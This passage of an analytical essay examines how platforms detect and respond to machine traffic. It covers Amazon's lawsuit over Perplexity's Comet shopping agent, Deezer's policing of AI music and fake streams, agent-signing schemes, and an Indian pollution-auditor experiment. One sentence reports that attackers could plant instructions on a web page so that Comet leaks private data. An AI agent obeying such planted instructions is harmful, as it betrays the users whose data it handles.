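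Two technical problems remain. None of these studies showed that a detector can keep false positives low across millions of people while agents keep changing. And none of the classifiers can identify whom an agent works for. A fraudster could use the same software as a runner shopping for shoes, and the two visits could look identical. Agents that sign their requests may help, but a signature that names the software doesn't prove that the agent is acting for a real customer.

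Better detection technology also wouldn't change who loses money when agents are reported. The publisher is well placed to recognize an agent because it sees the whole visit to its site. But if it sells ads by the view and advertisers refuse to pay for views by agents, it loses income on every agent it reports.

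## Amazon and Deezer: platforms that lose from machine traffic

Some companies try to detect machine activity. Amazon sued the maker of a shopping agent, and the French music streaming service Deezer labels music made with AI and refuses to pay for fake listening. Machines can cost both companies money, but for different reasons, and these losses affect what each company chooses to exclude.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

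Perplexity, an AI search company, launched an agentic browser called Comet in July 2025. Its built-in Assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. The law firm Cooley's case summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), explains how the Assistant works.

1. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The browser on the user's computer loads the page, as it would for a person.
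3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser.

Amazon therefore receives page requests from a real customer's computer and account. In a complaint filed on 4 November 2025 and quoted by PPC Land, Amazon said Comet also sent the same user agent as Google Chrome. Amazon alleged that its engineers had spent significant time learning to tell Comet's traffic from ordinary customers' traffic. Its advertisers pay for ads shown to people, so Amazon also had to find and remove the agent's ad views before billing.

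Amazon had asked Perplexity to identify the agent. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop (Amazon, 2025), the company says it requires all AI agents to act transparently in its store and that Perplexity refused. Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

Amazon put its damages at "well in excess of $260,000". Its ad business took in $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or about $260,000 every two minutes. The cost of filtering out one browser seems too small to explain the lawsuit, although it would grow if many agents posed as Chrome.

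### From the injunction to the amended complaint

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She considered the question close but thought Amazon would probably win, because it had not authorized the access even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

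On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. The CFAA applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without authorization, and the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was the one accessing Amazon's computers. They treated the Assistant as a tool and found that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They were also reluctant to interpret a criminal law so broadly that shoppers might be liable for using an agent, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains.

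The judges also weighed the harm on each side. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, but the judges found this weak and abstract as evidence of harm, and Amazon's security concerns did not convince them. They wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes this passage and reports that the court refused on 10 September to reconsider the ruling.

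Amazon can still set terms for its own customers. On 20 September, it blocked Muse, Meta's new AI agent, and told users that unauthorized agents violate its Conditions of Use. The next day, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

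The August ruling may protect Muse less than it protects Comet. The judges stressed that Comet's requests came from the user's computer, but according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. The difference hardly matters to advertisers, since neither agent looks at an ad the way a person does.

### Protecting advertisers or keeping out rivals

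Perplexity called the lawsuit bullying. In its appeal, it argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Perplexity benefits from this account, but Amazon did have a competing shopping assistant, Rufus, and a large ad business to protect. TechSpot puts Amazon's 2025 ad revenue at $68 billion, around 10% of its total revenue.

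Amazon also has an incentive to protect its advertisers. Because it owns the store and the ad system, it would keep the full price of any machine view it billed for, so *f*, the fee lost per dollar caught, is close to 1. But many of its advertisers sell in the same store and can compare their ad spending with their sales there. If machine views inflated their bills, they would be more likely to notice than a brand buying space on thousands of websites. That makes *r*, what Amazon gains by catching machines, larger too.

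However, protecting advertisers only requires Amazon to know which visits come from agents. If Comet identified itself, Amazon could easily remove its ad views from advertisers' bills and still let it shop. But Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that shopping agents should operate openly and also respect a company's decision about "whether or not to participate". Amazon could therefore still turn away an agent that met its other demands.

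Amazon has also restricted outside AI tools in its robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website bots may visit, according to Digiday. Bots can ignore this file, so the restrictions mainly stop those built to obey it. They also give the maker of a shopping agent a reason to hide it, which makes it harder to exclude the agent's traffic from advertisers' bills.

Amazon also has reasons for keeping agents out that don't depend on ads. Its complaint cited security researchers who found that attackers could use Comet to steal private data, for example by planting instructions for the agent on a web page. If an agent buys the wrong product, Amazon may also have to handle the return. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained that outside agents often get prices and delivery estimates wrong, though he expected Amazon to work with some of them eventually, according to EMARKETER. This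 suggests that Amazon objects mainly to agents whose terms it doesn't control.

Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman says that website owners need the power to turn away hostile visitors but will also claim more of it than they need.

The case therefore shows both motives, with stronger evidence that Amazon wants to control rivals. Concern for advertisers explains why Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, but not why it would turn away an agent that did.

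### When blocking a customer's agent pays

A store that earns money from ads can profit by blocking agents even when every agent is about to buy something. Let *s* be what the store earns on an order and *a* what it earns from the ads a person sees while shopping. An agent's order brings in only *s*, assuming the store doesn't charge for ads the agent loads. If the store blocks agents, a share *q* of their users come back and shop for themselves, and each of these orders brings in *s* + *a*. Blocking pays when

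*q* > *s* ÷ (*s* + *a*)

Suppose a store earns $5 from an average order, plus $2 from ads if a person shops there instead of an agent. These numbers are invented. Blocking agents is profitable if more than 71% of the blocked users come back and order themselves. If 80% do, the store earns an average of $5.60 for each blocked order instead of $5.00. If the agent would have saved each user $3 worth of time, the store gains 60 cents per blocked order, while each user who comes back loses $3 worth of time.

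A store without ad income gains nothing in this calculation, because *a* is zero and more than 100% of the users would need to return. This fits with what Chris Jones of PSE Consulting told PPC Land: almost all the merchants the firm speaks to are very keen to deal with agents. Amazon was the main exception among large British and American retailers. Other explanations are possible, since Amazon is also the store shoppers are most likely to return to, so its *q* is high.

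The formula leaves out fraud, returns and the cost of security, all of which could justify blocking some agents. It also leaves out the longer-term risk that shoppers get used to starting their shopping with an agent, which can compare Amazon with other stores. Eric Seufert, an advertising analyst quoted by PPC Land, thinks agents conflict with retailers' wish to control the customer relationship and earn ad money from what they know about shoppers.

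### How fake streams take money from musicians

Deezer's subscribers pay a fixed fee however much they listen. Streaming services typically keep part of their subscription income and put the rest into a pool, which they divide among the music's owners largely in proportion to streams. The details vary between services, but a simplified example shows who loses when bots listen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has a million subscribers who each pay $10 a month. It keeps $3 million, and the other $7 million goes into the pool. With a billion real streams, each one earns 0.70 cents. A fraudster then uploads some tracks and has bots play them 50 million times. The same $7 million now covers 1.05 billion streams, so each earns about 0.67 cents. The fraudster receives about $333,000 that would otherwise have gone to other musicians, while the service still keeps $3 million.

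For the service, *f* is therefore close to zero, but not exactly zero, because bots need accounts and a fraudster may pay for subscriptions. On an ad-funded free tier, a bot can also trigger ad views, which gives the service the same reason to overlook it as any publisher paid per view.

Deezer loses money from fake streams only indirectly. The losses are spread across so many musicians that most don't notice them, but a record label that owns 30% of the real streams loses 30 cents of every dollar paid to fraudsters. Such a label also negotiates the licences that Deezer depends on, so most of the pressure on Deezer to find fake streams probably comes from large labels.

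### What Deezer found and what it does about it

AI has made it cheap to produce tracks for bots to play. Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to the company announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). But these tracks account for 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still applied in 2026, fake plays of these tracks would make up at most about 2.6% of all streams.

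Deezer has to judge separately whether AI made a track and whether a person is listening to it, because a musician can hire bots to play a song made without AI, and real people can enjoy one made with it. To identify AI music, Deezer looks for signatures that music generators leave in the sound. It trained its detector on music from generators such as Suno and Udio, and can add others if it has examples. It says the detector is getting better at recognizing music from generators it wasn't trained on. To judge whether a person is listening, Deezer has to look at how the accounts behave.

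What Deezer does depends on which of these it finds.

| What Deezer detects | What it does |
|---|---|
| A fully AI-generated track | Labels it and stops recommending it |
| Fake streams of any track | Leaves them out when it pays royalties |
| Tracks linked to fraud, or unplayed for months | Plans to delete them |

Deezer announced the deletions in July 2026, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026). By August, it had removed more than 42 million tracks from its recommendations. A switch that lets users remove AI-made music from their search results is due before the end of 2026.

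Wendel calls it "evident" that people upload these tracks mainly for fraud. The 85% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it is a share of streams, not of tracks. If bots played a few thousand of the tracks heavily and hardly anyone played the rest, most streams would be fraudulent even if most uploaders were hobbyists.

Wendel also doesn't report how often the detector labels human music as AI-made. On a day when people make half of 180,000 new tracks, a 0.1% error rate would mislabel 90 human-made tracks, and their makers would lose Deezer's recommendations.

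### What Deezer gains

Listeners value the labels partly because they can't identify AI-generated music themselves. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% could not tell two AI-made songs from a real one, and 45% of streaming users wanted to filter such music out. A year later, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's own data suggested that 57% of people did (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). The surveys don't show that anyone would change services to get labels, but labels give a small service something to advertise that its larger rivals might not offer.

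Deezer also licenses its detector to other music companies, so it profits when people worry about the problem it measures, like White Ops with its botnet reports. But it publishes the 1% to 3% figure, which makes AI-made music look much less important than the upload figures do. A company interested only in selling detectors might have left that figure out.

### Michael Smith's thousand listeners

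Fraudsters can make a lot of money from royalty pools before anyone stops them. In September 2024, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, with using bots to collect more than $10 million in royalties over seven years. Smith obtained hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and had the bots play them on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. He spread the streams over so many songs that no single song attracted attention.

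The indictment includes Smith's arithmetic from 2017. The 1,040 accounts each played about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams. At half a cent each, the streams would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Unlike a human listener, each account was playing a song every 2.3 minutes around the clock.

The streaming services gained very little from this. If each account had paid $10 a month and the services had kept 30%, they would have earned about $37,000 a year, roughly 3 cents for every dollar that went to Smith. So *f* was tiny, but the scheme went on for years. Even when a service would lose nothing by catching fraud, it may gain too little to look hard for it.

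The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that pays US songwriters and music publishers their streaming royalties, stopped paying Smith in 2023 and challenged the streams. It earns no fee on individual streams and works for the songwriters and publishers who lose money from fake ones. In March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit about $8 million.

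### Fake traffic and unwelcome traffic

The table compares the two companies with an ad exchange that takes a percentage of each sale.

| | Ad exchange | Amazon's store | Deezer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns from an undetected machine | A fee on each ad view | The full price of the ad | Almost nothing on paid accounts |
| Who pays for the mistake | Advertisers | Advertisers | Other musicians |
| Who may push it to look | Advertisers who notice | Sellers who track their sales | Record labels and subscribers |
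| Genuine activity it may want to exclude | Little, since it earns a fee | Agents shopping for customers | AI-made music that people enjoy |

Self-interest is most effective against fake streams on paid accounts. Deezer loses almost nothing by refusing to pay for them, labels have good reason to complain if it does pay, and the money goes back to musicians with real listeners. The Smith case suggests these incentives are not enough when a fraudster keeps the number of fake streams on each service small and no label can see the accounts. An ad exchange has a weaker incentive because it loses a fee on every machine it catches and its customers often can't tell which traffic comes from machines.

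The same pressures can also lead a company to exclude too much, because its losses don't depend on whether the traffic is fake. If the tracks in the example were AI-made and real people had chosen to play them 50 million times, the other musicians would still have lost $333,000. Labels would therefore have a financial reason to want AI-made music removed even if nobody cheated. Amazon loses the ad income from an agent's shopping trip whether a fraudster or a loyal customer sent the agent.

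Deezer has so far been more restrained than Amazon. It keeps AI-made tracks available, lets users decide whether to see them in searches, and says that ending payment for them needs careful consideration. But it already excludes every track it identifies as AI-made from its recommendations, including those with real listeners, and at least 15% of the streams of such tracks in 2025 were not fraudulent. A rule aimed only at fraud would be based on who was listening, regardless of how the music was made.

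Amazon's customers have no such choice about outside agents. The clearest test of Amazon's motives would be whether it treats its own assistant and an outside agent that identifies itself the same way. Amazon is protecting advertisers if it doesn't bill them for ads either agent views and lets both shop under the same security rules, but it is using detection to protect its own position if it bills for ads its assistant handles while blocking the outside agent.

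## Schemes for agents to identify themselves

Amazon wanted Perplexity's shopping agent to identify itself, which would have spared Amazon the work of detecting it. But any program can put any name in its user agent string, so this identification is only useful if the website can check it.

### Checking a name against an address

*Explaining verified bot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method that Google published in 2006 for verifying its crawler's name. The website looks up the hostname for the visitor's IP address and checks that it ends in a Google domain such as googlebot.com. It then looks up that hostname and confirms that it leads back to the same address. The second lookup is necessary because anyone can give their own address a misleading hostname, but only Google can make a Google domain point to that address.

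Many companies also publish lists of the addresses their bots use. Forrester, in *81.8% of My “AI Assistant” Traffic Was Fake*, used these lists to check two weeks of visits to a new website. Of 33 requests that carried the name of an AI assistant, only six came from an address on the matching list. The other 27, or 81.8%, were false. Some were for files that often hold passwords, such as "secrets.yaml", so they probably came from people looking for ways to break in.

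Forrester warns against generalizing from one small site, and a single scanner could have sent many of the 27 requests. The share of fakes is probably lower on popular sites, since scanners try sites of every size while real assistants mostly fetch pages that people ask about. Perplexity's crawler failed the check on 24 of 36 requests, but some of those may have been genuine, because Perplexity sometimes uses addresses that aren't on its list. The check also can't detect agents that present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, because it only tests whether a declared agent is genuine.

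Address checks work less well for agents than for crawlers. Many agents run on rented cloud servers, where one address may serve several companies in turn.

### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth, a protocol Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, ties an agent's identity to a cryptographic key, so the agent can use any IP address. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft.

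1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed location on its own website.
2. For each page request, the agent uses the private key to produce a signature. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with the web address where the public key can be found.
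4. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can store the key for later visits.
5. The site applies its own policy. It may admit the agent, limit how fast it can load pages, charge it or turn it away.

Someone who copies a signed request can reuse the signature on the same site until it expires. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, but Cloudflare suggests about a minute. If someone steals the private key, the operator can remove the public key from its website, but sites that have stored a copy may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key for a while.

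| Check | What it confirms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User agent | Nothing | Any program can copy it |
| Name lookup | The address belongs to the named company's network | Says little about agents on shared cloud servers |
| Published address list | The address is on the company's list | Lists can be incomplete or out of date |
| Signature | The sender holds a key that the company published | Works only if the agent signs |

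### Who signs in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is in use but is not yet a standard. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. The group had planned to submit its texts for approval by the end of April, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls this experimental, and tells websites to keep relying mainly on address checks. Meta began signing some requests from Muse around 12 October without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome, which noticed the change, still sees few signed requests from Meta.

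Many other agents are hard to identify by any method. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that only seven published both a stable user-agent string and their IP addresses. Six used user-agent strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses, as a person would.

Cloudflare adds its own approval to the signature. In August 2025 it created a "signed agents" category for agents that follow instructions from end users and sign their requests, as Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains. It merged that category into its older list of verified bots in July 2026. To get on the list, a bot must identify itself reliably and behave well, which includes obeying robots.txt, according to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*. The list also marks whether only one company or many different users can operate each bot.

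The card networks have built on Web Bot Auth's signatures. In October 2025, Cloudflare worked with Visa on the Trusted Agent Protocol and with Mastercard on Agent Pay, which has since carried the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. To accept a payment, a shop has to know who operates the agent and whether the cardholder approved the purchase. Web Bot Auth leaves proof of approval to other systems.

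### What a signature doesn't prove

A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key published at a particular web address. If the address belongs to OpenAI, the site can reasonably conclude that the request came from OpenAI's service. But a fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. Meunier and Major say that a signature doesn't show whether an agent is benign or has permission for what it is doing.

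An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its web address and start again at another. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies this problem in markets where AI agents sell services. If a new identity costs little, an agent may do better by earning a good reputation, cheating its customers and disappearing.

A signature would identify the company behind an agent, but a site would still need to know that company's policy on robots.txt, and even well-known companies differ. According to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), OpenAI states that the file "may not apply" when a user asks ChatGPT to fetch a page, while Anthropic says its bots obey it in that situation too.

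The signature also names the agent's operator, not its user. Thousands of people may share one agent, and a publisher who wanted fake ad views could ask a signed agent to visit its own site. Cloudflare is trying to address this with a "Hashed User ID", a code that lets a site block one abusive user of an agent without blocking the rest. In November 2026 it announced a coalition to develop standards for showing whom an agent works for, but did not name the members. Rijo (2026) describes both in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

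A missing signature doesn't show whether a visitor is a person or a program, because people don't sign their page requests and neither do most programs. In *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) therefore advises organizations to limit risky actions whoever seems to be acting, for example with spending caps and a fresh confirmation from the customer. Similarly, an advertiser could pay only for completed sales, so it wouldn't pay for visits that didn't lead to a sale, even if it couldn't identify the visitor.

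### Proving that a visitor is an agent

A website that welcomes agents may still want to keep out simple scripts, which can send thousands of junk requests at almost no cost. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) propose a reverse CAPTCHA, in which a visitor proves that a language model is taking part. They reason that running a model costs money, much as solving a CAPTCHA takes a person time.

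In the first test, the site generates a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words from a secret template and asks a question about it, such as which of two receptors had the higher reading. Eight language models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly (96.5%), while two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per question, and their median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds.

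At a 21% pass rate, a script that could keep trying new questions would pass after about five attempts on average, so the site would have to limit attempts or remove the easy questions. An attacker could also have a model answer one question and then let a script do the rest. Asking questions more often would prevent this but would make more work for honest agents.

The second test classified visits by the visitor's behaviour. Twelve people, three kinds of agent and six kinds of bot made 720 visits to a test shop, and four classifiers labelled the visits by type with an average accuracy of 95.8%. None labelled a human visit as automated, but the test set contained only 24 human visits, by four people. Two of the classifiers labelled about 13% of the bot visits as agent visits.

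Proof-of-Agentness might protect a site from cheap spam but would do little for advertisers. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, answering a question costs about 0.08 cents, while an ad view is worth 0.81 cents at the ANA's average price. A fraudster could therefore answer a question for every fake view and keep most of the money. Advertisers also have no reason to prefer fake views from a language model to fake views from a script.

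### When it pays to sign

Slides for a 2025 IETF meeting argued that everyone's incentives are aligned, since users want to automate tasks, agents want to succeed at them, and sites want customers, including those who use agents. That is plausible for a shop that earns money only from sales. But a site funded by advertising wants people to see its pages, and an agent's signature is a sign that perhaps nobody is viewing them.

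A reliable name also makes a bot easier to refuse. PPC Land reports that the owner of the website PatronView counted how many pages each crawler read for every visitor it sent. The owner thought Googlebot was worth allowing at 46 pages per visitor, but blocked Anthropic's Claude-SearchBot, which read 35,000.

An operator has to weigh the sites that a signature opens against those that it closes. Let

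- *g* be the number of sites that admit signed agents but stop unsigned ones,
- *b* be the number that refuse signed agents but don't notice unsigned ones,
- *v* be what a successful visit is worth to the operator,
- *c* be the total fees that sites charge signed agents.

If the operator has to choose one policy for all sites, signing pays when

(*g* − *b*) × *v* > *c*

Suppose an agent visits 100 sites, and each successful visit is worth 10 cents to its operator. Sixteen sites admit the agent only if it signs its requests, and 14 admit it only if it doesn't. The other 70 admit it either way, but five of them charge signed agents 3 cents per visit. Signing gains the operator two extra visits, worth 20 cents, and costs 15 cents in fees, so the operator signs.

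Now one of the free sites starts refusing signed agents. Signing gains the operator only one extra visit, worth 10 cents, and still costs 15 cents, so the operator stops signing everywhere. The site's new policy achieves nothing, because the agent comes back unsigned and gets in. But 16 other sites lose a visitor they wanted, five lose their fees, and the rest can no longer easily separate the agent's ad views from people's. The site had no reason to consider these losses when it changed its policy.

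An operator could avoid the problem by signing only on sites where it helps. But it would first have to find those sites, and *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that most refusals don't appear in any published policy. In that study, about one site in five refused agents that identified themselves as AI, and most of these refusals disappeared when the agent claimed to be a browser. The sites were reacting to names they couldn't verify, so some might treat a signed agent better. And since most of the sites in DataDome's test turned no bots away, an agent often loses nothing by staying unsigned. To learn whether signing already helps agents, researchers would also need to count the sites that stop unsigned agents and admit signed ones.

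*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarizes a well-known economic argument that firms should honestly disclose the quality of their products even without rules requiring it, because customers assume the worst about a firm that doesn't. This argument doesn't carry over to web traffic, because a site that assumed the worst about every unsigned visitor would turn away nearly all of its human visitors.

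An agent's incentive to sign therefore depends on whether sites can detect unsigned agents. If the 15 sites that refuse signed agents could also stop unsigned ones, the agent would gain nothing there by hiding. Signing would then give it access to 16 sites, worth $1.60, for 15 cents in fees. But a publisher paid per view has little reason to detect agents, because it may lose income on every one it identifies.

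### Companies that sell the barrier and the way through it

Cloudflare helps write the Web Bot Auth draft, checks signatures for the websites it serves, keeps the list of verified bots and sells tools that block the others. In July 2025, on the same day it added signatures to its verification programme, it launched a service that lets sites charge crawlers for access. A site can't charge a crawler without knowing whose it is. TollBit, a smaller company, sells publishers bot analytics, a paywall for bots and agents, and licensed access to their content, according to its *State of the Bots*.

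Both companies can argue that payment rewards honesty. In the example above, if the 15 sites that refuse signed agents charged them 3 cents instead, the operator could reach all 100 sites for 60 cents in fees. It would end up $1.00 better off than with an unsigned agent, and the sites would earn something from each visit. Payment could therefore restore the incentive to sign that operators lose when sites block signed agents.

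But an unsigned agent could still enter all the charging sites in this example for free. An operator that knew which sites charged would sign only at the 16 sites that require it, and so pay nothing. Under a payment scheme, agents benefit from identifying themselves only if sites can also turn away agents that hide, which may be why TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* calls for requiring non-human traffic to identify itself. Such a requirement would also give TollBit more visitors to charge.

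Unlike an ad exchange, a company that sells blocking or paid access has more to sell when it recognizes a machine (*f* is negative). It therefore has an incentive to invest in detection, but it may also classify too many visitors as machines or encourage sites to block agents they would benefit from admitting. Nothing here shows that Cloudflare or TollBit has done this. A site that noticed it was losing customers could change its settings or its supplier, but it might not notice, because blocked visitors rarely tell the owner.

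Critics worry more about who decides which agents are acceptable. Anyone can publish a key, but Cloudflare's approval requires an application and more than 1,000 requests a day across several websites. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* says that Cloudflare also removes bots whose traffic drops off, and describes the system as both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. The minimum volume gives Cloudflare enough traffic to judge a bot's behaviour, but a new agent needs users to get the approval that would help it attract them.

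A website can check signatures itself and admit agents that aren't on Cloudflare's list, but many will keep the default settings. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found that a few intermediaries caused the refusals it measured, so one company's default can discourage signing far more than the single site in the example can.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes requiring platforms to disclose which agents they block and why, and requiring agents to identify themselves and the people they work for. Where a person could have visited anonymously, the agent would only need to show that someone had authorized it. If platforms published their blocking rules, an operator could see where a signature would help before sending its agent, and a website owner could see which customers' agents its supplier was turning away.

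## An experiment in who chooses and pays the auditor

Verification vendors earn money from platforms and publishers as well as advertisers, but the 2025 dispute left open whether this affects their findings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in India that examined the same problem among pollution auditors. The researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of more than 200 factories, then had other engineers repeat some of the measurements to check the auditors' reports.

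### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting factories to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory used to choose and pay the auditor.

Auditors who reported violations risked losing clients, while those known to be lenient could expect more work. The court had tried to prevent this by limiting how long an auditor could serve one plant and threatening to withdraw the licences of those who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped measurements and made up the readings.

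The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Factory owners then asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't acting on them, but the court refused.

### How the experiment worked

The study covered 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of them to a new auditing system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts.

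1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the rest 35,000 or 40,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

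Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the accuracy of the two systems.

### What the repeat measurements showed

Auditors working under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney gases. In the repeat measurements, 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

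| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat dust readings in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the auditors' dust readings still clustered below the limit more than the repeat readings did.

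Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely under the new system to report that a reading met the limit. So the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, pollution readings at plants under the new system were on average 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at plants under the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network to which all four researchers belong, describes the reduction as 28%. Most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. It fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers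 capped the most extreme readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

Plants were not clearly more likely to meet the limits, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

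### Why one change might not have been enough

A simple condition, which isn't from the study, shows how the parts of the new system could depend on each other. Let *k* be the profit an auditor would lose if an honest report drove the client away, and *m* the money saved by not measuring properly. If *d* is the chance that someone catches a false report and *L* is what the auditor then loses, lying pays when

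*k* + *m* > *d* × *L*

In an invented example, *k* is $200, *m* is $400 and *L* is $2,500. With a 1% chance of getting caught, lying brings in $600 at an expected cost of $25. Random assignment removes the $200, but the auditor still gains $400 by making up the readings. If the chance of getting caught rises to 20% but the auditor is chosen as before, the expected cost rises to $500, which is still less than $600. With both changes, lying saves $400 at an expected cost of $500, so the auditor does better by measuring.

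Duflo and colleagues make a similar argument in words. They add that a fixed fee has to cover the cost of the work, and that higher pay gives auditors more to lose if the regulator removes them. Without checks, auditors could keep the extra money or share it with the plant.

But the experiment tested the changes together because the sample was too small to test each one separately, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment, the fee or the repeat checks.

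The evidence about some parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, while reports under the old system hardly changed, which suggests that the bonus helped. However, auditors had also just seen how the formula scored their first-year readings, and some of the participating firms had changed. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after an unannounced check on one of their clients, which suggests that the checks mattered too.

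### The part of the reform that Gujarat left out

The regulator's leadership approved the changes in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audits, didn't approve them until 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor an official can choose them. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that Gujarat had also introduced fixed fees but still had not started repeating measurements at the plants, and that officials read the audit reports themselves instead. This admission is credible because 3ie helped fund the experiment and had an incentive to present the reform as complete. The report suggests that a limited budget or the influence of existing auditors may explain why the repeat measurements had not started.

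Accounts differ on who pays. The researchers' grant report, published by Grantome, describes central payment, while J-PAL describes plants paying a fixed cost. The difference may not matter much if the plant can't withhold the money or change auditors. It is more worrying that neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives a measurement of auditors' accuracy since 2015, so their accounts don't show whether the rules kept working after that.

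Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, two other Indian states, considered similar reforms but didn't adopt them. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They assign a supervising agency to monitor auditors but don't set how often anyone must repeat a measurement. One clause lets auditors accept audits that the company running the project assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. The environment minister said the process and rules were ready in June 2026, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

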